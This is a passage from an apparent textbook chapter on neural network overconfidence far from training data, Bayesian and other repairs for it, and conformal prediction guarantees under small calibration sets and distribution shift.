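The logistic regressions in the previous section were overconfident about new cases from the same population as their training data. Neural networks can also be overconfident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. For one large class of networks, confidence provably approaches certainty as an input moves away from the training data. This happens because of how these networks extend their predictions beyond the training examples, so adding more examples of the same kind doesn't prevent it.

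### A patchwork of linear functions

A neural network alternates between taking weighted sums of its inputs and passing each sum through a fixed function called an activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a chain of weighted sums, equivalent to a single linear function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear function in each.

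A network with one input x and two ReLU units might compute this logit:

logit = 3 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) − 1

Below x = 0, both units output zero and the logit is −1. Between 0 and 1 the logit is 3x − 1, and above 1 it is x + 1. Suppose all the training data lie between 0 and 2. The highest probability the network gives in that range is 0.95, at x = 2. At x = 10, far from any training example, the logit is 11 and the probability is 0.99998.

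### Following a ray outwards

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in nearly every ReLU network and in almost every direction. Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.

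In that final region the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. Its lead over another class l is

α (vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

and this grows in proportion to α. The softmax function turns the leads into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), with one term for each other class. Every term shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

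The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v within a region. If two do, the lead of one over the other can stay constant, as on the left side of the small example, where the probability of the other class stays at 0.73 however far x falls below zero. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have two classes with the same v in every outer region, and they know of no training method that would produce such a network. "Almost every direction" excludes only the directions in which two classes tie exactly for the fastest rise.

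The proof also covers convolutional and residual networks, because their extra operations are linear or piecewise linear too. It doesn't specify how far from the training data an input must be for confidence to become high, so Hein and colleagues measured this. They scaled up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

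Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing all logits by a temperature T divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit will still do so. With T = 3, the network reaches the same confidence roughly three times farther out. Only an infinite temperature would stop it, and the model would then assign equal probability to every class on every input, including ordinary ones.

### Where the theorem stops

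The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Networks can still be overconfident within that range. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back into it, all four of their ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. The theorem applies more directly to measurements without a natural ceiling, such as a blood value that is a thousand times too large because it was entered in the wrong units.

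The proof doesn't cover some architectures. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input, keeps the logits bounded. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues in its title that one such layer is enough. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain such layers. But bounded logits can still be large. If the largest logit can exceed the next largest by at most 15, confidence can still reach 0.9999997.

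*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that a related theorem on how ReLU networks extrapolate also leaves smooth activations needing separate treatment. The measured network, which used the smooth activation GELU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and flattens out near zero on the other.

A different design has the opposite property. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the logit of class k is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs:

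fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Every bump fades to zero with distance. Far from all the training inputs the logits are therefore nearly equal, and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove how far is far enough. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

(1/γ) log( A ÷ log(1 + Kε) )

where A is the largest total difference between the bump heights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough. This network is also a point estimate fitted by minimising log loss. So a single fitted setting doesn't have to produce high confidence far from the data, and the form of the model matters as well.

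### A Gaussian around the fitted parameters

The averaging described in the first section offers another way out, and it can start from an ordinary trained ReLU network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed it for networks with two classes. They use the Laplace approximation from the previous section, a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point:

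Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

Here H is the curvature of the training loss, I is the identity matrix and σ₀² is the variance of a Gaussian prior on each parameter. The Gaussian approximation to the posterior is narrow where the loss curves steeply, because the data determine the parameter well there, and wide where the loss is flat.

For the four patients in the previous section, a prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 gave a MAP estimate of 1.98. At that estimate, the data contribute 0.36 to the curvature and the prior contributes 0.16, so the Gaussian has a variance of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

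A Gaussian over a network's million weights would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. To avoid this, most practical versions freeze every layer except the last, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, and fit the Gaussian only to the last layer's weights. This amounts to Bayesian logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers produce. In timings by Kristiadi and colleagues, predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the point estimate, 1.7 with the last-layer version and at least 100 with versions that covered every layer.

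In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) used a close relative of the Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty from the last layer alone and from all layers, and found no practical difference. When GPT-2, an early language model, classified film reviews, the last-layer version separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the full version (a score of 0.82 against 0.84, within the variation between runs). It took a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory. Deep ensembles still did best in the image tests, but needed much more computation.

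### The softened logit

If the parameters follow a Gaussian, the logit for a given input is approximately Gaussian too, with mean f and variance v. The mean f is the logit given by the point estimate. In the last-layer version, v is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the input's feature vector. The averaged prediction is the mean of sigmoid(a) over this distribution of logits a. It has no exact formula, but it can be approximated well in three steps.

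Start by replacing sigmoid(a) with the cumulative normal curve Φ(λa), where λ = √(π/8). This choice gives the two curves the same slope at zero. Now Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below λa. If a is itself normal, then Z − λa is normal with mean −λf and variance 1 + λ²v, so the average of Φ(λa) is Φ(λf ÷ √(1 + λ²v)). Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives

averaged probability ≈ sigmoid( f ÷ √(1 + πv/8) )

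The number in brackets is the softened logit. It equals f when there is no uncertainty (v = 0) and gets closer to zero as the variance v grows.

If a model has a single weight with a Gaussian distribution of mean 2 and variance 4, its logit at input x has mean 2x and variance 4x². At x = 5, the mean is 10 and the variance is 100, so the softened logit is 10 ÷ √(1 + 39.3) = 1.58.

| Input | Confidence of the point estimate | Averaged confidence |
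|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1, to more than 80 decimal places | 0.83 |

The averaged confidence levels off because the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio approaches a constant. For very large x, every positive weight gives a probability near 1 and every negative weight gives one near 0, so the average is the probability that the weight is positive. For this Gaussian, that is 0.84 (the approximate formula gives 0.83). Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence levels off in the same way in any two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian over all its parameters or over the last layer alone, as long as the Gaussian has nonzero variance in every direction.

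The softened logit always has the same sign as f, so each predicted probability stays on the same side of 0.5 and accuracy doesn't change. People who already have an accurate network can therefore add the correction without retraining it.

### How much the averaging fixes

Under the theorem, confidence stays below 1 but doesn't fall to 0.5, and its limit depends on the width of the Gaussian. In the one-weight example, reducing the variance from 4 to 1 raises the limit to 0.96, and increasing it to 16 lowers the limit to 0.69. The width depends partly on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that confidence falls as the prior variance σ₀² rises and returns to that of the point estimate as σ₀² shrinks to zero.

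Held-out cases from the training population help little in choosing σ₀², because they lie close to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the value that gave high confidence on held-out images and low confidence on random noise. Their main test also used noise, scaled up by a factor of 100. In four two-class problems, the last-layer version reduced average confidence on this noise from 99–100% to 51–68%. This is a big improvement, but the test inputs were closely related to the ones used for tuning.

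It also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images of the two digits that are hardest to tell apart, from 99.9% to 79.4%. Networks of this type misclassify fewer than one digit in a hundred, so the corrected model's confidence was probably far too low on the images it was built to classify.

The proof covers only two classes. With all ten digits, the last-layer version still gave 99.9% confidence on noise scaled by 2,000, while a version covering every layer gave 56%. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, the last-layer version did better. Its confidence was 17%, close to the ideal 10%, while the version covering every layer gave 62%.

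Results on more realistic unfamiliar images were modest. Last-layer averaging reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. Confidence on familiar images also fell, and the chance that a random familiar image would get higher confidence than a random house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Most of the change was therefore a general lowering of confidence.

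Some of the moderation also comes from approximating the posterior with a Gaussian. For the four patients, the softened logit levels off at a risk of 0.91, while exact averaging with the same prior levels off at about 0.99. The true posterior is skewed and gives negative weights a probability below 1%, but the Gaussian gives them nearly 8%. Neither average reflects the possibility that risk stops rising at very high test values, because averaging over a model's settings can't express doubt about an assumption they all share, in this case that the logit is linear in the test value.

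*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) adapts the Laplace approximation to large networks and presents it as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) examines a related fault in the approximation. Many changes to a large network's parameters leave its predictions on the training data unchanged, and these changes follow curved paths. The approximation's Gaussian spreads out in straight lines, so parameter settings drawn from it can leave those paths and fit the training data badly. The thesis proposes a distribution that varies the parameters only in directions that, for small steps, do not change the training predictions. It reports better calibration than several established methods on a limited memory budget.

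The averaged confidence falls to 0.5 far from the data only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units. The function's variance is negligible near the data, so predictions there hardly change, but it grows with the cube of the distance, so the softened logit shrinks to zero far away. If the added variance in the one-weight example is x³, the averaged confidence is 0.74 at x = 5 and 0.58 at x = 100. The correction can be applied to a network that is already trained. However, the designer chooses the cubic growth, and the training data provide no evidence for or against it.

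### Repairs that keep a single setting

Kristiadi and colleagues say that ignoring uncertainty about the parameters is the primary cause of overconfidence far from the data. That seems too strong, because the RBF network avoids the problem without representing this uncertainty, and so do several fixes that keep a single setting of the parameters.

The simplest remedy is to train the network for low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network's highest class probability on them. For CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on new noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 8.9%. But a search for small changes to the noise that raised confidence still found images on which confidence averaged 98.5%. Hein and colleagues then trained on the highest-confidence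 image such a search could find near each noise image, and this average fell to 11%.

Training on noise lowered confidence on some real images but not on others. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other kinds of object, it was 76% before and after. The theorem still applies because the networks still have ReLU units. Noise still produced 99.9% confidence when scaled up far enough, though the median factor needed rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network. It stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

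A classifier can be guaranteed to have low confidence far from the training data if its output is modified. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine the classifier with two density models, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of background images. The final prediction averages the classifier's probabilities and a uniform guess, weighted by the two densities. If an input is nine times as likely under the background model, a two-class confidence of 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and if the background Gaussians are wider than all those in the training model, they dominate far from the data and the prediction tends to uniform. The proof gives an explicit distance at which this takes effect. Meinke and Hein fit the whole system by maximum likelihood, so even a maximum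 likelihood estimate can provably give near-uniform predictions far from its data.

Rashid and colleagues add an extra class that stands for "none of these". Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's final features. Far out along a ray, the features and the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the distance, but the extra logit grows with its square and eventually overtakes them. For almost every direction in a ReLU network, the probability of the extra class therefore approaches 1.

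To test this, Rashid and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar test images and counted how many noise images, scaled by 10,000, passed it. On all five data sets, at least 99% of the noise images passed with ordinary training, and none passed with the squared features. With an extra class but no squared features, the average share that passed ranged from 0 to 80%, depending on the data set.

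The squares made little difference on realistic images. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, an average of 51% passed as familiar with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 6.0% with the squared extra class and 5.7% with the plain one. Most of the improvement probably came from training both extra classes on 300,000 random images from elsewhere, as Rashid and colleagues did. The part of the method covered by the proof is therefore largely separate from the part that helps with realistic images. *ContraMap* (2026) applies the same general idea to robots that map their surroundings. It trains an extra output on noise and shows that, under a simple model of the data, the probability of that output rises with distance from what the robot has observed.

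### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Researchers call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises steadily as an input moves away from the training data. Nobody can check this at every point, so *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) measures the share of randomly sampled directions in which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) replaces probabilities with a guaranteed maximum error. It considers every function that fits the data within a tolerance and can't change faster than a given rate. The farther an input is from the data, the more their values can differ. The guarantee holds only if the true function also stays within that rate, which the user has to assume.

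A classifier can get the same property from its output layer if that layer is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The training data narrow this distribution nearby, but far away it stays close to the prior. In their paper on being "a bit" Bayesian, Kristiadi and colleagues trained such networks and found an average confidence of 57% on far-away noise for CIFAR-10, compared with 99% for the point estimate. On photographs of rooms and buildings, which look much more like the training images, confidence was 78%, slightly higher than the point estimate's 75%.

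One reason may be that the output layer measures distance between features rather than between images. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar photograph into features typical of a dog, the output layer receives nothing to indicate that the photograph is unusual. Tests on corrupted photographs and satellite images are therefore a better guide to realistic shifts than tests on noise multiplied by 2,000.

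Distance may also add little information to the confidence score. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined an image classifier's confidence with each image's distance from the class centres in feature space, and the distance did not help to detect wrong answers. The classifier had fitted its training data almost perfectly, so its confident predictions may already have been the ones close to a class centre. The two signals were only moderately correlated (about 0.39), so much of the remaining variation in distance may have been noise. This test used a crude distance measure, and measures that account for correlations between features or use the nearest training examples might do better.

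## What prediction sets can guarantee with few calibration points or changed data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves the fitted model alone, unlike the repairs in the earlier sections, which change the model's probabilities. It measures the model's errors on cases with known answers, then reports a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, instead of a single answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was fitted, so it holds even for a badly overconfident maximum likelihood estimate.

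### From held-out scores to a set of answers

The usual version is split conformal prediction. The analyst fits a model to one part of the data, then uses n labelled cases held out from the fitting, called calibration cases, as follows.

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer disagrees with the model. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability of the answer. For a numerical prediction, it can be the distance between the prediction and the answer.
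2. Compute the score of the true answer for every calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the score at rank k as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

With 20 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. If the 19th smallest score is 0.93, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.80 for dog, 0.12 for wolf, 0.05 for fox and 0.03 for cat, the set is dog and wolf. A model that often gives the true answer a tiny probability has a higher threshold and larger sets.

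The proof needs only exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Since the model was fixed beforehand, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is among the k smallest. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this argument and adds that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

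This guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, whereas the t interval for five measurements needed a normal distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that it holds even when the model fits extremely poorly. The sets are then large, possibly too large to be useful.

The guarantee also does not cover individual probabilities. The model in the example still gives "dog" 0.80, whether or not that is right. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, sets with at most one answer can achieve 90% coverage, and those sets may still leave out the right answer every time the classifier makes a confident mistake. Some sets can be empty. In a test on satellite images in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026), sets with a target of 80% held 0.83 answers on average, so at least 17% of them were empty.

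### How few calibration cases are enough

A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration cases. With eight, the threshold should be the score at rank 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A 95% guarantee needs 19 cases and a 99% guarantee needs 99. Five cases support a guarantee of at most 5/6, or about 83%.

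Even with enough cases for a finite threshold, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. The threshold computed from any one sample may cover a smaller share of future cases than the target. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, the share of future cases below a randomly drawn calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 20 cases, the realised coverage is therefore the 19th smallest of 20 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(19, 2) distribution. In general, if the threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

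| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 13% |
| 20 | 19 | 0.905 | 0.063 | 7% |
| 200 | 181 | 0.900 | 0.021 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.1% |

With 20 calibration cases, the chance that realised coverage falls below 90% is 39%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe reducing this chance by running the method at a stricter level than the target. Using the largest of the 20 scores instead of the second largest lowers it to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 29 labelled cases, using the largest score lowers it to just under 5%, which is enough to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage. The sets may be large, though, because they depend on the single worst case in the sample.

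### Coverage for some groups and not others

Coverage is also an average over new cases. If 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and 10% are children, coverage of 95% for adults and 45% for children gives overall coverage of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. This meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the correct answer for most children. Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness, as in the earlier example of two groups that share one confidence score.

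If the groups are known in advance, the remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each from its own calibration cases. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee but needs at least nine calibration cases. The groups can also be the true classes, which matters when one class is a rare disease.

This guarantee can't be extended to every individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every input for every distribution would have to include any given answer at any given input at least 90% of the time. This is because the population might contain an extremely rare input that always has some unlikely answer. A sample would almost never include that input, so the data could not rule it out, and the method would have to allow for the unlikely answer at every input. A method that returned all answers 90% of the time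 and none otherwise would do as well.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

When the new cases come from a different population, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using linear regression and a 90% target. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test cases but 82.2% on test cases resampled to favour certain values of two of the five inputs.

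The correction applies only to covariate shift. It weights each calibration score by w(x), the density of its input in the new population divided by the density in the old one. The threshold is the smallest value for which the calibration scores at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight. This brought average coverage in the aerofoil test back to 90.8%.

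Reweighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration cases. A common formula for the effective sample size is

effective n = (Σ w(xᵢ))² ÷ Σ w(xᵢ)²

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cases are routine and 20 are difficult, while the new population is split evenly between the two. Routine cases get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and difficult ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives an effective sample size of 64. If 90% of the new cases are difficult, the effective sample size drops to about 25, and the realised coverage varies nearly as much as it would with 20 unweighted cases. In the aerofoil test, the effective sample size accounted for the extra variation in coverage almost exactly.

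If a new case's own weight is more than 10% of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every answer. This is sensible for an input that the calibration data barely represent, whereas a ReLU network's predictions can be near-certain far from its training data. But the proof requires every kind of input in the new population to be possible in the old one, so it doesn't cover inputs that are entirely new.

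In practice nobody knows the density ratios, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels from the new population. The classifier's odds that an input is new are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant of proportionality cancels out. Coverage averaged 91.0% with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier.

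That test was favourable because it had only five inputs and a shift that logistic regression could represent exactly. Even so, the random forest used to estimate the weights was overconfident. It gave about 2% of the inputs it encountered a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Estimating the ratios is much harder with images or text. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that the same kind of weighting can restore calibrated probabilities when the ratios are known or can be estimated well, and calls the problem hopeless when they are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved.

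Correcting for label shift requires less information, because each class needs only one weight, the ratio of its frequencies in the two populations, however complicated the inputs are. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adapts both prediction sets and binned calibration with these weights.

### Preparing for the worst shift of a given size

Someone with no data from the new population can still choose how large a shift to guard against. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) widen the prediction sets until they keep their coverage under every shift up to that size, whether it affects the inputs, the labels or the relation between them.

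One way to measure a shift is by ρ, the average of (w − 1)² over the old population, where w is now the density ratio for the input and label together. If a threshold covers a share β of old cases, its coverage of new cases is β plus the covariance between w and whether a case is covered. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, so

worst-case coverage = β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

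For a small shift of ρ = 0.01, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires a threshold that covers 92.6% of old cases. The change from 20% to 50% difficult cases has ρ = 0.56, so the threshold must cover 98.7%. A finite threshold at that level needs at least 74 calibration cases, compared with nine when nothing changes. Protecting against an unspecified shift therefore quickly becomes difficult when labels are scarce. Reweighting needs fewer calibration cases because it uses the direction of the shift as well as its size.

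The guarantee depends on choosing ρ large enough, and old data can't determine how much future data will differ. Cauchois and colleagues look for parts of the calibration data where coverage is poor and choose ρ so that the sets would still work if future cases came mainly from those parts. They describe this choice as heuristic. The choice assumes that the future will differ from the past about as much as parts of the past differ from one another.

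They tested it on new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another standard image collection. Ordinary conformal sets included the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%, even though other researchers had gathered these images by carefully repeating the original procedures. The robust sets had higher coverage under all three ways of estimating ρ and were not much larger.

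Simeone and Romano give a related bound for calibration with weights chosen in advance. Coverage can fall below the target by up to twice the weighted average of the total variation distance between the distributions of each calibration case and the new case. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. If it is 0.05 for every calibration case, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. Giving less weight to older cases helps if they differ more from the new ones.

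### Recalibrating with unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the new population are often plentiful and can also be used to correct the probabilities themselves. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) starts from the fact that covariate shift doesn't always spoil calibration. Even if the inputs that receive a confidence of 0.8 change completely, the model stays calibrated as long as its answers to them are still right 80% of the time.

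They turn this into a penalty added to log loss during training. At each confidence level, it compares the average probability of being right on old inputs with the average on new ones. A second output layer, trained on the old labelled data, estimates these probabilities, so the penalty needs no labels for the new inputs.

The main test used two datasets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and one of photographed house numbers, SVHN. The researchers trained a small network, LeNet-5, on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on that third dataset.

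| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling on old data | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting old cases | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| New penalty, unlabelled new inputs | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Training with labels from the new collection | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The penalty removed about two thirds of the error, while temperature scaling and reweighting did almost nothing. An earlier method designed for worst-case shifts reached 23.7% on SVHN, so the new penalty's lead there is small. The new penalty's ECE of 21.5% is still very poor, about twenty times the error achieved with labels. One likely reason is that the second output layer is a point estimate fitted to the old data, so it may be wrong about house numbers in the same way as the classifier. The method also assumes that the relation between input and label hasn't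 changed.

Doula corrects prediction sets after a sensor change by using unlabelled pairs of images of the same scene, one from each sensor. A model trained on these pairs translates labelled old images into the new format, and the translated images keep their labels and serve as calibration cases. Because the translation is imperfect, a second step measures how much less confident the classifier is on real new images than on translated ones and subtracts that difference from the permitted error rate α.

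Without the second step, coverage fell more than one percentage point short of the benchmark in 11 of 328 combinations of data set, shift and translation model. The second step restored coverage in all 11, to 97.8% on average, but made the sets 1.8 times as large. For satellite images translated from radar to colour, the measured difference was 0.32, more than the total permitted error of 0.1. The method then used the strictest threshold available, which made the sets safe but not very informative, with an average of 2.5 answers out of four compared with about one before.

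The second step works only if the classifier becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. Doula acknowledges that when a shift increases errors without lowering confidence, it is inherently hard to detect without new labels.

Treating the model's own top answers on new inputs as true labels is even riskier. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a lower bound on coverage for this method, but the bound falls further below the target as the shift grows. In the setting it analyses, a 90% target gives sets with about 0.9 answers on average under any shift, so the sets don't get larger when the model gets worse.

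### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

All these methods have to assume something about the shift. Suppose a method produces prediction sets from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs, and guarantees 90% coverage whatever the new labels are. If every new case belonged to class A, the sets would have to include A at least 90% of the time. If every new case belonged to class B instead, the method would receive the same data and produce the same sets, so they must also include B at least 90% of the time. The same is true for every class. With ten classes, the sets must therefore contain at least nine classes on average. Doula states the general result that the worst-case average size is at least 1 − α times the number of classes.

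A similar argument applies to calibration. Let c be the average confidence on the new inputs after any correction that uses no new labels. If all the top answers are right, the ECE is 1 − c, and if all are wrong it is c. One of these is at least 0.5, so no such correction can guarantee an ECE below 0.5 under arbitrary shift.

Less extreme cases also cause trouble. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, and half the patients at a clinic have the disease. At a second clinic, 78% of results are positive instead of 60%. Under covariate shift, a patient with a negative result still has a 12.5% chance of having the disease. Under label shift, the extra positives mean that 80% of the second clinic's patients have the disease, and the chance after a negative result is 36%. The test is right for 78% of patients under covariate shift and 86%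 under label shift. The clinic can't tell which shift occurred from the test results alone, however many it collects. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly without knowing which kind of shift occurred, even when these two are the only possibilities.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for coverage within each class and calculate how many new labels would solve the problem. Their method sets a separate threshold for each class, using labelled cases from the new population. With ten classes, it needs 57 labelled cases per class to set finite thresholds that give 95% certainty of at least 90% coverage in every class. Locating the thresholds twice as precisely takes about four times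 as many labels, and rare classes require more labelling if the cases arrive unsorted by class.

Guaranteeing average coverage requires far fewer labels. Whatever the shift was, nine labelled cases from the new population are enough to guarantee 90% average coverage with a finite threshold, and 29 are enough to be 95% sure that the resulting prediction sets reach 90% coverage. A few dozen labels can provide a guarantee that unlimited unlabelled data cannot, which is also why hospitals recalibrate risk models on their own patients.

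## Experiments on test data that resemble the training data

Deep networks are too complicated for the theory in the previous sections to predict how overconfident a particular one will be, so researchers measure it. In the simplest experiments, the training, held-out and test examples come from one collection, so distribution shift cannot explain any overconfidence on the test set.

### Fewer errors, worse calibration

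In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet-5, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs of 100 kinds of object. The ResNet made fewer errors (28% against 45%) but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 16.5% against 4.9%.

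One set of experiments varied a single design feature at a time. Making a network deeper, with 64 filters in every layer, substantially raised the expected calibration error, as did widening a 14-layer network. Both changes tended to reduce classification errors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

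Increasing weight decay had the opposite effect. When Guo and colleagues increased it in the 110-layer network, the ECE kept falling well after accuracy had peaked. In Bayesian terms, the best-calibrated point estimate needed a stronger prior than the most accurate one. The best networks of 2015 on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

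### Log loss after the training cases are right

The same study tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs, or passes through the training data, the researchers cut the size of the training steps tenfold, and both test error and test log loss dropped. Log loss then began to rise again, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

This can happen because, as in the logistic regression for four patients, larger weights keep lowering the training log loss even after the model classifies every training case correctly. Suppose a two-class network has reached that point, with a logit of 3 in favour of the true class on every training case. Doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles the logits and lowers the training log loss from 0.049 to 0.002. If the same network gets 75% of test cases right, with logits of the same size, doubling them raises the test log loss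 from 0.80 to 1.50, because the loss on each wrong answer roughly doubles.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured log loss separately on correctly classified and misclassified test images. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and saw overall test log loss rise after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. The whole increase came from the misclassified images. Log loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, so the network was becoming more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

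### Dividing the logits by one number

Temperature scaling, which corrects confidence after training, puts a temperature T into the softmax function:

probability of class k = e^(zₖ/T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

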